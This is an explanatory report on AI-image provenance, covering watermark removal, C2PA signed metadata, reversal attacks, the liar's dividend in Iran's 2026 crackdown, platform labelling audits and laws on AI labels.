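Better engineering may not prevent watermark removal. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot erase it without seriously damaging the item. They prove that no strong watermark can exist under two main assumptions: the attacker can judge whether a changed item is still good, and can make changes that usually keep it good.

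The proof relies on the detector rarely flagging unmarked items. Such a detector must treat nearly all acceptable versions of a picture or text as unmarked, so an attacker who can move among those versions will tend to end up at one without the watermark. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on several published watermarks for AI models and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. They expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

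The theorem shows that removal is possible, but not that it is easy or that many people will attempt it. Defenders of watermarks can reply that a watermark is useful even if an expert can remove it. Young and colleagues expect state-backed attackers to be able to defeat every signal they studied, but see watermarks as useful against hobbyists. Google's watermark survived somebody's alterations to one copy of the Maduro picture, which supports their view.

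This reply is weaker than it looks. An expert can turn a stripping method into a tool that anyone can use, as happened with visible marks. The fakes that lose their watermarks may also be the most dangerous. Suppose experts make 20 of 400 synthetic images and strip the watermark from all of them, while 90% of the 380 made by casual users keep theirs. Experts then account for 5% of all the synthetic images but about a third (20 of 58) of those without a watermark.

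### Linking a watermark to signed metadata

Researchers at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, looked for a way to combine signed metadata and invisible watermarks so that each compensates for the other's weakness. In their scheme, a company that generates an image signs a manifest, attaches it to the file and keeps a copy in a database. It also adds a watermark containing the copy's reference number. If somebody removes the manifest, software can read the number from the watermark, fetch the copy and compare the hash in it with the hash of the image.

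The scheme's third check is a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a picture's general appearance and compares with a database of known images. Small changes to a picture usually leave its code the same. Different pictures can also produce the same code, so Young and colleagues regard fingerprints as a tool for human investigators, not as proof.

They then worked through what a checking tool might find. The manifest check has three possible outcomes, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, including failures to reach the database. That makes 75 combinations on paper, of which the researchers list 60 that attacks or errors could produce. Only 20 of these give high confidence, and they do so by two routes:

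1. The file has a valid manifest, and the hash in it matches the image. This accounts for 16 combinations.
2. The file has no manifest or one that doesn't match, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash does match. This accounts for the other 4.

Of the 60 combinations, 20 lead to a confident answer, and the other 40 range from low confidence to no conclusion. Some combinations are more common than others, so a tool would not necessarily reach a confident answer a third of the time. Young and colleagues expect most files to carry no usable signal until more companies adopt C2PA.

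The second route can defeat a forger who replaces a picture's true manifest with a false one, because the watermark still leads to the true one. But it relies on matching hashes, so it helps only when somebody has removed the metadata without changing the picture. A screenshot or resized copy does not match, even if its watermark is readable, and the watermark then counts only as low-confidence evidence.

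A high-confidence result, like any valid signature, does not guarantee that the record is accurate. Microsoft can vouch for the record's contents when its own servers both generate and sign the image. Someone who controls an ordinary computer may be able to make its software sign a false statement. Phones give more protection. Young and colleagues want cameras to sign inside a secure enclave, a part of the hardware that the rest of the device cannot tamper with.

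The scheme therefore works best for an AI company that wants to identify its own images. It works less well for a photographer who needs to prove that a real picture came from a camera when people call it fake.

### Reversal attacks

A reversal attack makes real media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear real. Making real media appear synthetic may not require forgery. In Young and colleagues' example, an attacker uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph, and the tool correctly records that AI modified it. If a checking site reports only that the picture is "AI-generated or modified", people may be misled into dismissing the whole photograph, even though the detector made no mistake. Young and colleagues recommend displaying the edits in detail, which would reduce this risk.

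An attacker can also make an AI picture that closely resembles a real photograph. When a detector correctly flags the imitation, the attacker can cite that result to cast doubt on the photograph. Young and colleagues argue that only a digital signature on the original reliably protects against this.

Something like the first kind of reversal happened in April 2026, apparently by accident. Donald Trump shared a collage of eight Iranian women who, according to the post, faced execution. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) reports that the photographs showed real women who had been arrested or had disappeared after protests in January. Somebody had added black backgrounds and smoothed the faces, probably with AI, which made the pictures look fake.

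Iran's judiciary called the post "fake news" and denied that the women were about to be executed. The post was wrong to claim that all eight faced execution, but a court had sentenced one of them, Bita Hemmati, to death. The Iranian embassy in South Africa then posted pictures of eight women generated entirely by AI and joked that they too were about to die. An "AI" label would have applied to both sets of pictures, obscuring the important difference that only the first set showed real women.

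To make a synthetic picture appear real, an attacker has to remove the signals that identify it as AI-generated and add false evidence that a camera took it. Young and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker signs that evidence with a stolen certificate. C2PA can take the certificate off its trust list, but only after somebody discovers the theft. Until then, even a thorough checking tool could present the fake as a verified photograph.

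Older, unsigned kinds of metadata are even easier to abuse because anyone can change the recorded date or place. A tool that displays this metadata beside signed records makes a false date look more reliable than it is.

### Showing the public only the surest results

These attacks help explain why Young and colleagues advise showing the public only high-confidence results and keeping weaker ones, such as a watermark in an altered copy or a matching fingerprint, for investigators. If a tool does show weaker results to everyone, it should distinguish them clearly from the strong ones.

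The advice protects people whose genuine pictures a forger has marked as AI-generated. When an official-looking tool wrongly flags a picture, the suspicion is hard to dispel, and most people can't investigate the result.

But under this advice, the tool would also show nothing for most media. The early version of the Maduro picture that looked like a photograph of a television screen would fail both routes to high confidence. So would the clearer copy in which EBU found patches of Google's watermark. A tool that followed the advice strictly would have withheld correct evidence that the picture was synthetic, and the public would have had to wait for fact-checkers.

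How much evidence this wastes depends on how often people forge watermarks. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the detector found a watermark in 769, of which 763 were synthetic. If forgers had added the watermark to another 60 real images, or one in every 100, a positive result would still be right about 92% of the time. That is strong evidence for someone with no other information, but most of the errors would be real images that somebody had chosen to discredit.

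The strict rule therefore seems sensible for notices that a platform attaches automatically, since people see them without asking and may never look further. Someone who uploads a picture to a checking site has asked for evidence, so the site could show a message such as "Watermark found, but this copy has been altered". No experiment seems to have tested whether people understand the difference between that message and a confirmed result.

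Showing nothing about a picture's origin may also become more harmful if the spread of credentials makes people suspicious of media without them. Young and colleagues suggest that tools might then need to display a message that the origin cannot be established. This would at least let people distinguish a picture the tool had checked from one it had not.

### The liar's dividend

People can also benefit from doubt without altering a file, by dismissing real evidence as fake. Researchers named this advantage the liar's dividend in 2018 and predicted that better deepfakes would make such denials easier to believe.

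The best experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024). In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Some responses falsely called the story misinformation and either stressed that nobody can know what is true any more or urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents.

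Both kinds of claim increased support for the politician, across party lines. Williamson writes in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* that claiming "fake news" preserved more support than apologising or saying nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but had little effect when participants saw video of the misconduct. In a further experiment, a fact-check could remove the benefit.

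The finding about video is encouraging but may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues published their paper in February 2024, before most people had seen AI video that could pass for a recording. If video protected against false doubt because people thought it was hard to fake, that protection should have weakened since then. Measuring the change would require repeating the experiment.

The false claims did not reduce participants' general trust in the media. A politician can therefore gain from a denial without making people noticeably more cynical, at least after a single exposure. The experiments measured support for the politician, so we can't tell how many participants believed the story was false. Some may have known it was true and welcomed an excuse to keep supporting the politician.

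If a politician would call a damaging video fake whether or not it was, the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly affect a careful reader. The number of fakes in circulation matters more, because it affects the reader's starting estimate of how likely the video is to be fake. Someone who used to think that one such video in 50 was synthetic, and now thinks that one in three is, has reason to hesitate even without a denial. Fakes on one side of a dispute can therefore help people on the other side deny genuine evidence.

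### Iran in January 2026

Protests over the collapse of Iran's currency began on 28 December 2025 and grew into a challenge to the government. Security forces killed many people, most of them on 8 and 9 January, during a near-total internet shutdown. By April, according to Alimardani, the Human Rights Activists News Agency had confirmed more than 6,700 deaths.

Videos soon emerged from a forensic centre at Kahrizak, near Tehran, where families were searching for relatives among the bodies. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Inside Kahrizak* describes how journalists checked the videos. The building matched an architect's drawing of the centre. A screen showed photographs of the dead, each dated 9 January, and its caption indicated that there were 250 of them. A later photograph matched a place shown in a report from the centre by Iranian state television, which blamed "rioters" for most of the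 killings.

Meanwhile, fakes filled the gap left by the shutdown. Chopra (2026), in *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction*, reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information, found seven AI-generated protest videos with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. DW, the German broadcaster, traced one video of a crowd holding up phone lights to an Instagram user who said openly that she had made it with AI because the protests had inspired her. But others shared it as genuine, and one copy had more than 750,000 views.

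One AI-generated image showed hundreds of bodies piled up in a Tehran morgue. After people learned it was fake, government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph of a young woman mourning at Kahrizak, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of* (2026). France 24's journalists worked out where in the courtyard she had been standing by matching a brown-and-beige wall and a white building in the photograph with verified videos and a satellite image.

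An accurate AI label on the picture of piled bodies would not have prevented this, and might have helped the people who denied the killings. They were right that the picture was synthetic, but wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose, to treat that as evidence about a different photograph and about whether the killings had happened.

Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) adds that the state's defenders demanded impossible proof of each reported killing while accepting official denials without question. No provenance signal would overcome this double standard, because someone who has decided not to believe a picture can always ask for another check.

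The same doubt later worked against the Iranian government. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that US strikes hit a school in the city of Minab on 28 February, and that Iranian authorities put the dead at around 170, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated. Later checks confirmed it was authentic.

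These cases show that people on several sides dismissed real pictures as AI-generated, but not how many others believed those claims or how much AI contributed to the distrust. Iranians had reasons to distrust official pictures long before image generators existed. Alimardani also argues that audiences surrounded by fakes stop trying to tell real pictures from fake ones and withdraw, but her main example is a single reply on X. Schiff and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that false denials work, though in a far less violent setting.

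### Faking the test instead of the picture

Someone who wants to discredit a photograph can fake a detector's result instead of forging a watermark. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike on Tehran on 1 March. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, as proof that the photographs were very likely AI-generated. Two specialists who examined the heatmaps said they did not look like the output of real forensic software, and one thought AI had produced them.

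Kouchari posted his originals beside the published versions, which he had edited heavily, and wrote that he did not expect this to persuade his accusers. The accusation kept spreading despite the originals and even though a second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

In another case, an account with a scientific-sounding name ran real forensic software on a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran. The software analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, so it picked up compression traces that had nothing to do with whether the photograph was genuine. The account's thread gained more than 600,000 views. Craig Silverman, a journalist who investigated the case, calls such displays "forensic cosplay".

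Readers cannot verify a test result from a picture of it, but a link to a public tool would let them repeat the test on the original file. This is another argument for opening image detectors to everyone, although a negative result would still not settle every dispute.

A signature made in the camera would have given Kouchari better evidence than his originals did. His pictures reached newspapers through a service credited as Parspix/ABACA, and DW found AI-generated pictures from Iran credited to SalamPix/ABACA. A reader who knew this had some reason to doubt the agency credit, and a camera signature would have helped separate the real pictures from the synthetic ones. anlen and Alimardani suggest that photo agencies should require at least basic credentials.

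People who recorded the killings in January faced a harder choice. Guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone who had footage of the protests. Some witnesses photographed only the blood on the pavement, because lifting a phone higher might have exposed them. A signed record of the time, place and device would have made those pictures harder to dismiss, but it would also have made it easier to find the person who took them.

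Alimardani and Rigot point to apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt their recordings and control what identifying information goes with them. They want camera and editing software to add credentials by default, and they want witnesses' anonymity protected. Even then, a witness who leaves out the time and place to stay safe loses the details that would best rebut a claim that the picture is old or from somewhere else.

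## How a hidden mark becomes a visible label on platforms

Most people who see a picture in a feed will never upload it to a detector or open a signed record. They learn what a hidden mark contains only if the platform turns it into a visible label, which takes five steps:

1. The generator marks the picture.
2. The mark survives until the picture reaches the platform.
3. The platform's software reads the mark.
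4. The platform's rules call for a label.
5. The person looking at the picture sees the label.

If any step fails, the person learns nothing from the mark. The overall success rate is therefore the product of five rates, each measured among the pictures that passed the earlier steps. If every step worked 80% of the time, coverage across the first four would be 0.8⁴, or 41%. Making one of those four work every time would raise coverage only to 51%.

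The fifth step probably works much less often than that. In the British experiment with an article from The Conversation, only about one participant in nine seemed to read and remember the label under the picture. At that rate, with 41% coverage, people would learn the origin of fewer than 5% of the synthetic pictures they looked at.

Creators can skip the first three steps by declaring their use of AI when they upload a picture. Hidden marks matter most when creators don't declare it, and those who want to deceive people usually don't.

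### Marks that never reach the platform

Some tools add no mark. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in 2025, the version for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). People can also run freely available models on their own computers, where no company can make them keep a mark.

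Metadata is often lost by accident. It is stored in the file separately from the image data, so software that saves a new copy has to include it deliberately. Many platforms leave it out when they make smaller copies of an upload for different screens. Paquin (2025), a supporter of the C2PA standard, says incompatible file formats can also strip credentials.

Older publishing systems cause similar losses. Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, an assessment for businesses, cites a June 2026 test in which only three of nine major platforms automatically took in files signed under the C2PA standard. The other six ran into file-transfer limits, moderation procedures or old software that strips metadata.

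Platforms can have good reasons to drop metadata. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software writes those details into the footage, a platform that preserves the metadata could expose her.

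A platform can also read the metadata at upload, add a label and then drop the metadata from the copy that people see. If somebody downloads that copy and posts it elsewhere, the second platform has no metadata to read. TikTok planned to address this by attaching Content Credentials to downloaded content, according to MacRumors' *TikTok Becomes First Social Network to Auto Label AI-Generated Content* (2024).

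Invisible watermarks can fill some of these gaps. In January 2025 the NSA, a US intelligence agency, and its partners described using a watermark and a fingerprint to recover lost records, much as Microsoft's scheme does. But a platform has to run the right detector to find a watermark. Google's watermark was probably the only signal left in the widely shared copies of the Maduro picture, and Facebook could have found it only with access to Google's software.

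### Tests that post AI content and wait for a label

Journalists have tested whether platforms label undeclared AI content by making and posting some themselves. In October 2025, The Washington Post generated one video with Sora and confirmed that its Content Credentials included the words "Created using Generative AI". Its reporters then posted the video to eight platforms using the default settings.

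All eight platforms removed the credentials from the copy they showed. Only YouTube added a notice, "Altered or synthetic content", but it appeared in the description, where people would see it only if they clicked through. YouTube therefore completed the first four steps and largely failed at the fifth.

One video can't show how often each platform fails. The test also went beyond what some companies had promised. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

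Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve.

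Labelling had improved on four of the five platforms by Indicator's second audit, in March 2026. Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms as before. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that did not do better than in October.

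These audits are the best evidence of how well platforms label AI-generated content that creators don't disclose, but they probably overstate how much of that content gets labeled. All the generators in the March audit came from large companies that have promised to mark their output, and the auditor did not try to hide anything. Someone posting a deceptive picture can take a screenshot of it first or use a generator that doesn't mark its output. Counting content that creators do disclose would raise the overall labeling rate, but mostly by adding items that were never meant to deceive.

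Because every item was synthetic, the audits also say nothing about how often platforms label real pictures by mistake.

### Why a picture gets a label on one platform and not on another

Many failures in the March audit came from incompatible software. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets metadata standards for news organisations, analysed the results and reported that all three companies describe AI content with the same vocabulary but store the description in different places. OpenAI and Google put it in a signed C2PA record, but they use different versions of the standard. Meta puts it in an ordinary, unsigned metadata field.

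Each platform looked in only some of these places:

| Maker of the image | LinkedIn | Pinterest | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (simpler C2PA record) | Label | Label | No label |
| Google (more complex C2PA record) | Label | No label | No label |
| Meta (ordinary metadata field) | No label | Label | Label on some images |

LinkedIn read C2PA records but not the ordinary metadata field, while Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest checked both but could not interpret Google's version of the C2PA record.

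This explains why LinkedIn and Pinterest tied. Each recognised two of the three companies, and if Indicator used the three companies' tools about equally, that alone would give each a score of 67%. But they missed different companies' images, so a reader who learned from LinkedIn to expect a label on Google's images would be misled on Pinterest.

Failures of this kind are easy to fix. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places, and platforms could check both. YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled everything that came from OpenAI, which shows that labelling can work when platforms look for the information where the generator writes it. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, argues that platforms have the engineers to adopt the standard immediately and that only a lack of will is stopping them.

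The remaining failures are harder to explain from outside the companies. Instagram failed to label some images from Meta's own generator, and Indicator found that results also depended on the device used for the upload.

### From "Made with AI" to "AI info"

A platform can read a mark correctly and still show a misleading label. Meta's labels began with a case about a video of Joe Biden that somebody had edited, without AI, to suggest inappropriate behaviour towards his granddaughter. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* explains that the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended labelling misleading altered media instead of removing it. In May 2024 Meta started to label content "Made with AI" when its software found an industry-standard mark or the person posting the content said it was AI-generated.

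The label soon appeared on real photographs. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) describes how people triggered it by using a tool called GenFill for small edits, such as extending a background. The first three steps had worked as intended: the editing software recorded that AI had changed the picture, the record survived, and Meta read it. The rule was at fault because it gave the same label to retouched photographs and wholly invented scenes.

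Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Meta's Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, explains that the new label was meant to cover content either made or edited with AI. The new wording isn't accusatory, but it is less informative. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* quotes the accompanying notice that the content "may have been modified with AI", from which a reader still can't tell a colour correction from a fabrication.

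Meta later treated the two cases differently. According to a help page from early 2026, Meta puts "AI info" directly on a post when the file's marks indicate that AI created the content. If they indicate only that AI modified it, people have to open a menu to find out.

This protects photographers from a label that most people would misread, but it assumes that smaller edits matter less. Leibowicz's counterexample is a fake clip of a president in which AI generated only a single profanity. If someone used AI to add a weapon to a real news photograph, the platform might also mention it only in a menu. Showing what changed, as Microsoft's researchers recommend, would serve readers better than either rule, but it requires a more detailed record than many files contain.

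### How often people open the labels

Meta has published unusually detailed counts of how people responded to its labels from 1 to 29 October 2024, when the labels already read "AI info".

| | Times the label appeared | Times people clicked or took another action | Actions per 100,000 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 6 |
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 7 |
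| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 320 |

Michael Wessel said that 0.006% of Meta's users engage with its AI labels. That figure matches Instagram's rate in this table, which is a share of label appearances, not users. If he took the figure from there, the share of users who have ever opened a label could be far higher, because someone who scrolls past 10,000 labels and opens one adds 10,000 appearances but only one action.

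The counts don't measure how many people read the labels, but they are good evidence against hiding information behind a click. If people so rarely open a label in front of them, very few will search a menu for one they have no reason to expect.

### Platform rules at the end of 2026

On 2 December 2026 Meta announced stricter rules for Instagram and Facebook. Creators must now label photorealistic AI images and video, as well as realistic AI audio. Images are the main addition, because Meta previously required disclosure only for video and audio. Cartoons and minor edits remain exempt.

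When Meta detects realistic AI content without a label, it stops recommending the post and notifies the creator, who can add a label or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly fail to label such content also lose recommendations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Instagram now warns some creators before they publish if their file contains a sign of AI use. It also promises that a label alone will not reduce a post's reach (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*).

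That promise addresses one reason creators stay silent, although viewers may still lose interest when they see the label. The penalty should persuade creators who rely on recommendations, but it will do less about a fake that spreads because a well-known account posts it to its own followers, as happened with the Maduro picture. Those followers may also see the post without a label, since the measure Meta describes limits the post's reach.

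Labeling depends on detection, which Instagram admits is incomplete. Instagram also expects to label some content wrongly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, warns that stricter enforcement could put more labels on content that doesn't deserve them. Creators already complain about this. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that systems on several platforms have flagged work by people who pride themselves on not using AI, some of whom see the label as a "scarlet letter".

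According to Satish M's *AI Labels Everywhere* (2026), YouTube has also made its labels more prominent, and in 2026 it began labeling some photorealistic AI videos that their creators had not declared as AI. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* advises brands to check for and dispute wrong labels on videos with little or no AI content.

In October YouTube Music started to label songs created mainly with generative AI. Two weeks later, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) found no label on nine songs by three acts that the music press had described as AI-made, including one song with almost 32 million views. The check proves little, because YouTube was still introducing the labels and Token Runner found no labelled song to confirm that its method could detect the label.

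TikTok requires visible labels on AI content that shows realistic people or scenes, and more than three billion videos have received labels through its systems, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. That total doesn't measure coverage without a count of the videos that should have had a label. In Indicator's March audit, TikTok failed to label about two in three.

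X, which left the C2PA coalition after Elon Musk bought the platform, is testing automated labels that explain why its software flagged a post. Hutchinson (2026), in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, reports that X hopes the explanations will help creators challenge mistakes, and that X would use their responses to train the system. Readers could also benefit if the explanations showed whether the software had found a mark in the file or relied on the content's appearance.

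Smaller platforms may have no specific rule for AI-generated content. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined the published policies of 40 popular platforms in 2025. Just over two-thirds addressed AI-generated content explicitly, and the rest relied on their general rules.

### Whether the chain can hold on an open internet

Rubinlake cites *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, as a warning against exaggerating what provenance systems can do for security.

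A strong argument for that caution is that anyone can release a generator that adds no marks, write an editing program that drops them or open a site that ignores them. Each new participant in C2PA raises the coverage of ordinary content, but someone who wants to deceive needs only one way around the system. Even with very high coverage, viewers could therefore conclude little from a missing label on a picture that someone had reason to fake.

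*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that the C2PA specifications fall short. According to Rubinlake's summary, the paper's formal analysis found that they fail to meet their own security goals. The paper warns that relying on the standard too early could mislead platforms, lawmakers and the public. A visible label increases that danger because it turns a technical result into a plain statement that few people will question.

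Supporters of the standard concede part of this. Paquin writes that C2PA is "not a silver bullet" and compares Content Credentials to the label in a piece of clothing, which people can cut out, leave off or fake. Their remedies are to back up the metadata with watermarks and to certify products. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes the certification programme as part of a move from a standard that products support to one that people rely on. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms often read the data internally without showing it to users, but he expected more of them to display it.

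The chain is still useful. All three platforms consistently labelled OpenAI's content, which shows that cooperation can work, and labels on casual fakes and harmless AI pictures still inform people. But a missing label doesn't show that a picture wasn't made with AI, because cooperation among companies doesn't bind people who don't take part. Promoters of the standard should not suggest that an unlabelled picture has been checked and found authentic.

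### What laws require for machines and for people

Laws can make companies take part, but many regulate only some of the five steps. The main rules are outlined below.

| | Marks for machines | Notices for people |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Companies that provide generators must mark the output | Organisations and professionals must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text |
| California | Large generators must add hidden marks, and new cameras must offer them from 2028 | Large platforms must show the origin data they find, from 2027 |
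| China | Generators must write a record into the file's metadata | Generators and platforms must both add visible labels |
| India | Generators must embed lasting origin data | Generators and large platforms must both show prominent labels |
| South Korea | Generators may use hidden marks for some output | Generators must clearly label output that people could mistake for reality |

#### The European Union

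Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generators to mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a machine-readable form. "Deployers", the people and organisations that use the generators, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave older generators more time to add machine-readable marks. Those on the market before 2 August had until 2 December, according to the law firm Steptoe. The delay did not apply to the visible disclosure of deepfakes. A guide by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, also limits the delay to machine-readable marking.

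Under a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the law, providers should combine several layers of marking, and deployers should label deepfakes and certain AI-written text. Companies that break the law itself risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

An ordinary reader learns nothing from the marks alone. The duty to disclose deepfakes does help the reader, but it has a large gap because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist who made something like Weber's picture of Maduro would probably have no duty to label it. Someone who only shared it would not be a deployer either, because they never used the generator.

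Article 50 doesn't require platforms to read the mark and show a label. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society. It lists prominent marks on deepfakes as one way to do so, but leaves platforms some choice of methods. EU law therefore secures the first step of the chain more firmly than the third and fourth. The marks will help fact-checkers immediately, but they will help other people only as far as platforms use them.

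#### California

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as Article 50, also starts with generators. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must put hidden marks in images, video and sound and offer a free detector. They must also offer users a visible label, but because users can decline it, readers who never use a detector gain little from this part of the law.

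An amendment that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 covers the later steps. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check whether uploads contain standard origin data and make what they find "conspicuously available" to users. They also may not knowingly strip that data. These duties address the failures that The Washington Post and Indicator found more directly than Article 50 does.

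Much will depend on what counts as conspicuous. A label on the picture would inform people as they scroll, while an icon that opens a record would mostly inform those who already have doubts. The law covers data that platforms find in a file and does not oblige them to recognise a fake without any. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add origin data to what they capture, which should help photographers who need to prove that a picture is real. Adding the data is optional for users, so a witness in danger can decline.

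#### China, India and South Korea

China goes furthest in turning hidden marks into visible ones. Before India's rules took effect, Gao and colleagues described it as the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI content wherever people post it publicly. Since September 2025, generators have had to add both a visible label and a record in the metadata. Platforms have to look for the record and, if they find it, label the item as AI-generated. If they don't find it but the user declares AI use, they label the item as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a record nor a declaration but they detect other signs of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content.

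People in China should therefore learn something about an item's origin, and how strong the evidence is, without opening a detector. They may not notice the difference between "possibly" and "suspected", though this would be easy to test. The rule could also produce many false labels, because a platform that fears punishment has a reason to label doubtful items "suspected".

India adopted a similar approach in February 2026. Large social media companies have to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer and display a prominent label if it is. The duty therefore reaches ordinary users, whom Article 50 largely leaves out. Like China's rule, India's relies on detectors that make mistakes when a file has no mark.

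South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on the companies that offer generators. They must tell people that output is AI-generated, and do so clearly when it is realistic. The person who generates a picture gets this notice but already knows the picture's origin. People who see the picture later on a social network benefit only if the visible label survives, and cropping can remove it.

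#### Compliance in advertising

Advertising is a useful early test of such laws, because companies place the ads and can identify who made them. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU, India, China and New York all required labels on some ads by November 2026. Meta's own rule is broader. Meta made AI disclosure mandatory and automatic for ads on Facebook and Instagram from 1 June, according to Compare the Cloud.

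In the first large check of disclosure, Resemble AI, which sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands and flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as containing AI media. Only two of the flagged files disclosed it (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Around 70% of the flagged media looked realistic.

False alarms can't explain the result, although Resemble AI has a commercial interest in finding undisclosed AI and its software must have made some mistakes. The figures imply a total of about 37,000 files, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would account for roughly 340 of the flags. That would leave more than 3,000 flagged files with only two disclosures among them.

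A more serious doubt is where the disclosures appeared. Meta shows "AI info" next to "Sponsored" at the top of only some ads. Others have it in a menu, and some ads with minor changes carry no AI information. A count that left out the menus would understate how many advertisers had complied with Meta's rule, but it would better reflect what people see, since hardly anyone opens a menu to find out how an ad was made.
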